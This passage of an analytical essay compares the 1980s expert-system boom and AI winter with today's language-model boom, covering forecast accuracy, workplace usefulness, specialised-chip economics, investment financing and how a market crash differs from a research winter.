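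In METR's results, models are weak at tasks that need judgement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models do substantially worse when people assess the work as a whole than when a program checks it. The November update included tasks of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy when a computer can check the answer and hard when nobody will know for months whether an idea was good.

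AI may also be speeding up its own development, which did not happen to any important extent in the 1980s. Anthropic allowed METR to study this inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings: capabilities since October 2025 have advanced about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own work probably accounts for most of the gain. Outsiders cannot check these findings well. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

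Benjamin Todd, a writer who follows AI forecasts, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most had been too low:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
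| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in 2024: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. Leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that readers would have done well to assume that anything promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

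The mathematics results are the clearest break with the 1980s. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, though formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given such a result a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027, partly from a belief that answering hard questions with known answers was very different from having new ideas. Someone applying the first-step fallacy argument would also have expected a large gap between the two, but in mathematics it turned out to be small.

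Mathematics is also unusually well suited to language models, since a proof can be checked line by line. Progress may not be as fast in management or medicine.

### Ability and usefulness

Better scores have not brought equally large gains at work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test that the research group Epoch AI made from its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. People graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. An attempt that February, in which one researcher tried to hand over his own job, had failed on every task.

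*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch tested for its November report met the standard it expects of employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. Epoch's staff know what good work there looks like, but Epoch is one small employer, and its staff may be strict when grading a possible replacement.

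Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap in a much larger setting, as MIT Sloan described in September 2026. AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent, but software releases rose by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. Senator's example of medical diagnosis is similar, because diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's work. Writing code is a larger part of a programmer's job, but someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it.

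This is the best evidence for the second premise. If customers have paid for a 180 percent increase and get 30 percent, some will be disappointed. But a 30 percent rise in releases is a large benefit, and few buyers of expert system shells got a comparable one. Todd also notes that AI has not yet had a large effect on employment or national output, as most forecasters expected.

### Three ways a boom can end

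The third premise, that booms of this kind end in winters, rests on very few cases. AI as a whole has had one clear winter, which is not enough to show how often booms collapse. If "of this kind" means booms whose technology cannot do what was promised, the premise is nearly true by definition, and the argument depends on whether language models are such a technology.

Senator does not accept the third premise either. A boom, the paper argues, can end in three ways:

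- **Disillusionment.** Expectations were unrealistic, and when people see this, companies close projects, research money dries up and proposals avoid the word "AI". This is what happened to expert systems.
- **Realism.** The boom deflates slowly as people learn what the technology can and cannot do. It becomes one component of larger systems.
- **Explosion.** The technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did after the hype of the late 1990s.

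Senator hopes for realism and thinks it is the most likely ending, but does not rule out an explosion. To make realism more likely, the paper draws three lessons from expert systems: researchers should be careful about their claims, treat AI as part of a larger system, and start with a customer's problem instead of a technology. Rule-based programming eventually became a feature of databases from Oracle and other companies.

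The three endings rightly correct the idea that a winter is inevitable, but they can overlap, since a technology can outlast a crash, as the internet did. Haigh argues that even if language models live up to the hype, their investors will "surely be disappointed", because investors in the hottest areas always are. Railways changed the United States in the nineteenth century, but European investors paid for far too many of them, and the banker J.P. Morgan bought up the struggling companies cheaply. A collapse in funding would therefore be weak evidence that language models had failed.

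The paper is also out of date on where the present boom stands. Senator wrote in 2025 that generative AI was just approaching the peak of the hype cycle, but Gartner had announced a year earlier that it was past the peak.

### An accident followed by restriction

Senator describes another possible cause of a winter, one that was absent in the 1980s. Companies racing to be first may release systems whose risks they do not understand. If this led to a disaster with great loss of money or life, governments would almost certainly respond with "onerous and overly-broad" rules, and funding for both research and products would dry up. Criminals or hostile groups could also cause such a disaster by misusing the systems.

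In the 1980s, AI systems could do too little to cause a serious accident. Expert systems mostly advised trained staff, and when XCON, which configured computer orders for DEC, made a mistake, the result was usually a missing cable. DARPA's autonomous vehicle began its trials at walking pace. Language models now act on their own for hours, so a winter set off by an accident is much more realistic.

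Governments might also act before any accident. Mowshowitz thinks AI may be less than a year from improving itself without human help, and that this would probably end very badly. As one way out, he suggests that "we could stop the labs". Funders would then have to leave because AI could do too much, whereas they left expert systems because those systems did too little.

Neither event is likely to be a winter in the usual sense, since interest in AI would probably rise. The closest precedent is the 1970s, when a few officials cut funding for particular laboratories while the number of people interested in AI kept growing. Competition between companies and between countries would also make a lasting restriction hard to enforce. Senator does not estimate how likely a disaster is, and the history of expert systems does not help to estimate it, so this argument cannot rely on the comparison.

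### Dismissing forecasts by citing past failures

People can also misuse the history in the opposite way, by treating every bold forecast as a repeat of old hype. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict that AI would soon solve important open problems in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of neural networks, called the forecast "pure fantasy", but it came true within about 15 months.

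Haigh's column compares today's forecasts with Simon's from 1960, which were wrong by decades. Haigh also argues that language models are unlikely to produce new ideas, because they build text one word at a time from patterns in what people have written. That was a reasonable guess in 2024, but the mathematics results have refuted it. Simon's failure shows that clever people can be badly overconfident about AI, but it isn't evidence about what a different technology can do 65 years later.

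Some recent forecasts were hype. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the loudest public predictions. By August it had settled five, and only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was right. The four misses included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for being loud are a small and biased sample, as was Beating's larger collection.

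In February 2026, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo did a more careful test. They had helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, and they checked its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. They were judging their own work, but their figures show that *AI 2027*, one of the most aggressive forecasts of 2025, was too fast by about a third. By comparison, the median AI researcher in the 2024 survey seems to have been wrong about mathematics by nearly three decades.

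Simon's record would have given as much reason to doubt Schmidt's forecast, which came true, as to doubt one by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, which the Ledger lists as a miss.

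## Hardware and investment in the 1980s and now

Writers also draw two narrower parallels between the booms. Both relied on special hardware, and in both, investors paid large sums before they knew what the products would earn. Either parallel could hold even if language models are nothing like expert systems.

Today's AI runs mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which chip makers first designed to draw images in video games. Some cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, also design custom AI chips for their own data centres. Hackaday (2025), a website about electronics, compared AI processors to SCHEME-78, Steele and Sussman's experimental chip for running Lisp directly. According to the article, Lisp machines vanished as AI funding dried up and mass-produced processors outpaced them. Sales of the machines fell before Strategic Computing's budget peaked, so competition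 from those processors hurt them before the funding cuts did.

### Could ordinary chips win again?

Lisp machines lost to ordinary processors that sold in far larger numbers and improved faster. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, a 2021 paper by Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth, offers a way to check both conditions. It imagines a buyer who can either buy one special chip and keep it, or spend the same money on a series of ordinary chips, each faster than the last. The special chip is the better choice if

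```
Ps · T  >  Pu · (e^(rT) − 1) / r
```

Here *Ps* is the speed of the special chip, *Pu* is the speed of an ordinary chip at the start, and *r* is the rate at which ordinary chips improve. *T* is how many years of ordinary chips the special chip's price would buy. The left side is the work the special chip does in *T* years, and the right side is the work the ordinary chips do.

Suppose that the special chip is twice as fast. Ordinary chips improved by 48 percent a year at their best, and at that rate the special chip wins only if *T* is less than about 3.2 years. From 2008 to 2013 they improved by only 8 percent a year, which raises the limit to about 16 years. A maker that sells more special chips can charge less for each, which shortens *T*. Thompson and Spanuth estimated how many chips a maker has to produce before the design pays off:

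| Yearly improvement of ordinary chips | Special chip 100 times as fast | Special chip twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 83,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 8% | 15,000 | 81,000 |

Lisp machine makers had together produced perhaps 7,000 machines by 1988, and in Moon's own benchmarks the Symbolics 3640 was about twice as fast as Motorola's chip at equal clock speeds. By this test, they needed to sell about 140 times as many machines. The comparison is a little unfair, since a leading-edge chip cost about $80 million to develop in 2018 and far less in the 1980s. But even with a threshold ten times lower, the whole industry would have needed to sell about 14 times as many.

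The numbers are very different for AI chips. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend $725 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). An order worth $3 billion, less than 0.5% of that spending, would buy 100,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. At the slower rate of improvement, that volume is enough to justify a chip with only a twofold advantage.

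AI chips also offer a larger advantage over ordinary processors than Lisp machines did. Thompson and Spanuth list four features that make a task suitable for special hardware: many of its calculations can be done at once, they come in a predictable order, they need little traffic to and from memory, and they tolerate imprecise numbers. Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which has all four features to a large degree. Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, estimated in 2017 that a GPU ran one well-known image recognition network at least 35 times as fast as an ordinary processor. Nvidia had an interest in a high figure, but even a third of it would be far more than Lisp machines could offer. Lisp programs jumped between small functions, followed pointers to unpredictable places in memory and needed exact answers, so special hardware could mainly reduce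 overheads such as type checks.

Senator notes that research laboratories bought most of the special machines of the 1980s, in small numbers, while some of the richest companies in the world now make AI chips and connect them to other computing equipment. The connection matters because a Lisp machine replaced a customer's whole computer and its software, whereas a GPU works alongside an ordinary processor that runs the operating system, so customers can keep what they have. Symbolics offered a similar arrangement by putting its processor on boards for the Macintosh and the Sun, but by then its sales had collapsed.

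Nvidia's main hardware threat comes from chips more specialised than its own. The GPU is the general product with the larger market, and a cloud company's custom chip is closer to the Lisp machine, so the precedent slightly favours Nvidia. But unlike Symbolics, a cloud company that designs its own chip is also the chip's largest customer, and can fill thousands of servers without persuading anyone else to buy.

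### The hardware lottery

A change in AI methods could still leave the chips underused, because Nvidia now depends heavily on one approach to AI, as Symbolics did on another. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), by the AI researcher Sara Hooker, uses its title as a term for cases in which an idea succeeds because it happens to suit existing computers and programming tools, not because it is better than its rivals.

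Neural networks are Hooker's main example of the hardware lottery. Researchers had worked out the essential methods by the 1980s, but ordinary processors did calculations one at a time, and a large network needs a huge number done at once. Parallel computers such as Thinking Machines' Connection Machine had no consumer market to bring their prices down. Neural networks spread only after researchers started using GPUs, whose development video game players had already paid for. Hooker also describes Lisp and Prolog as a lottery in software, because they made it easy to write the if-then rules of symbolic AI but not neural networks.

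Hooker does not discuss Lisp machines, and they only partly fit the argument. Symbolic AI kept its language when it lost its special computers, and expert systems declined even though they could now run on cheap hardware. The hardware lottery better explains why no strong alternative was ready in 1987 to take over their customers and investors.

We seldom learn how a losing idea would have done on the right hardware. Neural networks make a good example because they eventually got the right hardware, but an idea that never did might also have been a bad one. The computer scientist Rich Sutton has argued that the methods that make the best use of growing computing power always win in the end. If so, neural networks won on merit, and standard hardware lets new ideas compete on equal terms. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, two researchers at Google DeepMind, consider this view in a post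 on Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip designers, but are not convinced. They think the dominance of one kind of chip may hide the lottery, because nobody can see how other approaches would perform.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a paper about how language researchers should respond to large models, adds that researchers can also influence hardware. They can help create a market for chips that are not yet common by writing programs for them. MIT's Lisp programmers went further and built the computer they wanted. It worked very well, but only a few thousand people wanted to buy one, so influence over a computer's design is of limited use without customers.

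Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also propose that hardware is too specialised if it cannot adapt to new approaches. Lisp machines would have passed this test. The CADR could emulate another manufacturer's computer, and Symbolics sold tools for programming in Fortran, C and Ada. This flexibility did not help, because a Sun workstation could do the same things for less. GPUs had a mass market as well as flexibility. Nvidia had already made its graphics chips programmable enough for scientific work when AI researchers needed them.

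*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes a current version of Hooker's worry. Chips optimised for Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, could hold back text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage and then refines it. If the field switched to such a method, the most specialised chips would lose the most and general GPUs the least. In the meantime, the lock-in may be bad for research, but it protects chip makers' sales because a rival method has to beat Transformers on hardware built for them.

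### Who paid then and who pays now

Senator puts typical estimates of corporate investment in AI in 1985 at around $1 billion and compares this with the AI Index's figure of more than $252 billion for 2024. Prices have roughly tripled since 1985, so the real increase is about eightyfold. The 1985 figure is rough, and Senator does not say what it includes. Lisp machine sales were only about $85 million that year, so if the estimate is right, most of the money must have gone into companies' own AI groups and the consultants and software firms that served them.

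Government money had indirectly helped to create this market. During the 1970s, DARPA moved from funding institutions to funding specific projects, and Phillips writes that American AI researchers began to look to industry to continue their work. Some joined new AI groups in large corporations, and others founded companies with venture capital. DARPA continued to fund much of the university research.

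The largest spenders now are cloud companies. The combined total for four of them was $725 billion for 2026, up 77 percent from the year before, though it includes buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend $180 billion to $190 billion that year and expected a significant increase in 2027. Google's cloud business took in $20 billion in the first quarter, up 63 percent from a year earlier, and had $462 billion in unfilled orders.

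Amazon's cloud revenue rose 28 percent to $37.6 billion in the same quarter, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet and Amazon outpace Meta in AI* (2026). At those rates the two cloud businesses would bring in about $230 billion a year, against combined planned capital spending of about $385 billion. Data centres last for several years and both companies have other income, so the gap isn't a loss. But Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for long-lived assets, had fallen by 95 percent in a year to $1.2 billion, so it would have to borrow to build faster.

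The Bank of England expects the AI-related bonds of the large cloud companies to exceed $305 billion in 2026, more than double the 2025 total and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank also estimates these companies' total debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion (Dow Jones, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). Some of the commitments do not appear as debt in the companies' accounts. For example, a separate company borrows money to build a data centre, and the cloud company promises to rent the centre for years or to cover the lender's losses.

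Ordinary shareholders have invested too. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to the Beating commentary on Huxiu. A day later, the market valued it at $1.18 trillion. By comparison, LMI's investors put in $40 million over the company's life.

### How a fall would spread

The difference in who pays also affects who would lose money, and how quickly the losses would reach people with no interest in AI:

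| Payer | What the money buys | What happens if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| **1980s:** DARPA | Research and machines for laboratories | Researchers lose grants |
| Corporate AI groups | Lisp machines, shells and staff | Groups close and suppliers lose sales |
| Venture funds | Shares in start-ups | The funds lose their stakes |
| **Now:** cloud companies | Chips and data centres | Chip makers and builders lose orders |
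| Bond buyers and other lenders | Data centres, often through separate companies | Losses reach other credit markets |
| Public shareholders | Shares in chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers | Investors who have borrowed must sell other assets |

The AI industry's losses in the 1980s mostly did not spread beyond the people who first bore them. When Symbolics's sales fell, its employees lost their jobs, its shareholders lost their money and its landlords lost rent. Digital and General Motors could close an AI project with little effect on their profits.

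The chain of financial links is longer today than in the 1980s. If investors lowered their forecasts of AI revenue, cloud companies would order fewer chips, and the firms that build data centres for them would find it harder to refinance their loans. If a project failed, its lenders could call on the cloud company's guarantee, and the company would have to pay this previously hidden commitment just when its own income was disappointing. Investors who had bought AI shares with borrowed money might have to sell government bonds to repay their lenders.

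The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for instance, a chip maker invests in an AI developer that spends the money on the chip maker's products. Both companies then look healthier, but both suffer if either one stops. The Bank thinks the growing connections make stress in one area more likely to spread, and that a more severe shock could reach government bond markets. It also found that recent swings in AI shares had limited effects elsewhere and that the British financial system had been resilient. Those swings were only a mild test of the danger it describes.

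Stronger revenue makes a fall less likely, but it would not make one less damaging. Cloud companies have real customers and growing sales, which the sellers of expert system shells mostly lacked. Orders worth $462 billion are also a good sign, but they depend on customers being able to pay, and some of those customers may be AI developers that rely on new investment.

### Market crashes and research winters

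Predictions that "the AI bubble will burst" often combine two events, a fall in share prices and a fall in AI research. The recent drop in Nvidia's share price illustrates the difference. Beating's commentary reported that Nvidia had lost 46 percent of its market value in seven weeks. MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026) similarly reports that by 20 November the shares had fallen for seven weeks in a row and stood more than 47 percent below their early October peak, leaving the company worth $3.03 trillion.

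Investors had begun to doubt that demand for AI would last, but much of the fall in Nvidia's market value had other causes. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned during a personal scandal, its board began investigating his conduct, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission was reported to be examining its accounting. AFP's *Nvidia falls more than 6 per cent* (2026) reported that the company lost more than $400 billion in the first two trading days after the scandal broke. It lost another $1.16 trillion in the seven sessions to 20 November. The total fall was about $2.7 trillion, so probably more than half of it came after the scandal. The fall before the scandal is better evidence of doubts about AI.

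Nvidia's quarterly revenue, meanwhile, was 103 percent higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026). Anthropic raised its $81.3 billion the day before Nvidia's shares fell by 14 percent, so investors were still willing to put money into AI. Nvidia's accounts should be read with some caution, however. On 4 December the company delayed its quarterly filing because of "material weaknesses" in its internal controls, and its shares fell by another 7.8 percent that day, according to Dow Jones' *Nvidia Shares Extend Losses as Accounts, Huang Future in Focus* (2026).

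The Lisp machine business was already declining before the stock market crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 percent in a day. Lisp machine sales had peaked in 1986, and LMI had filed for bankruptcy six months before the crash. People sometimes connect the crash with the AI winter because both began in 1987, but Strategic Computing's budget rose in 1988. The Dow was back at its earlier peak by August 1989, while attendance at AI conferences kept falling for another ten years, through one of the strongest stock markets in American history.

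In the internet crash, the Nasdaq index lost about 78 percent of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, and many internet companies failed. But internet use kept growing every year, and attendance at AI conferences slowly began to recover. Senator describes the 2000s as the era of big data, when Google, Amazon and Facebook used search and recommendation methods that had originated in AI research. Researchers who worked on learning from data found jobs at companies that survived.

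The crash did damage research that depended on the profits of failing industries. Bell Labs, where researchers had developed networks that read handwritten digits, belonged by then to Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment. Lucent's sales collapsed with the telecoms market, and the laboratory shrank sharply. Conference attendance figures don't show such losses, because researchers who change employers can still attend.

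A milder downturn came in 2022, when technology shares fell heavily and private investment in AI fell by 22 percent, its largest yearly drop since 2013. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, near the bottom of the market.

These cases show that either event can happen without the other, but the two are probably more closely connected now than in 1987 or 2000. In the 1980s, the university laboratories that DARPA funded did not depend on Symbolics's share price. Senator notes that today's models need so much computing that researchers have moved from universities to companies. The same investors therefore pay for the products and much of the research, and a company that has to save money may cut long-term projects first.

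A crash would also leave less useful infrastructure behind than the one in 2000 did. Telecoms companies had laid far too much optical fibre, which lasted for decades and later carried cheap internet traffic. AI chips become outdated within a few years, though the buildings and power connections last longer. For a time, universities and small companies might be able to rent computing cheaply from owners who needed the money.

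Spending would have to fall a long way before researchers had less computing power than they do now. Symbolics's product sales dropped 45 percent in the two years to 1988. If the four cloud companies cut their planned 2026 spending by the same percentage, they would still spend about $400 billion, close to the record $410 billion they spent in 2025.
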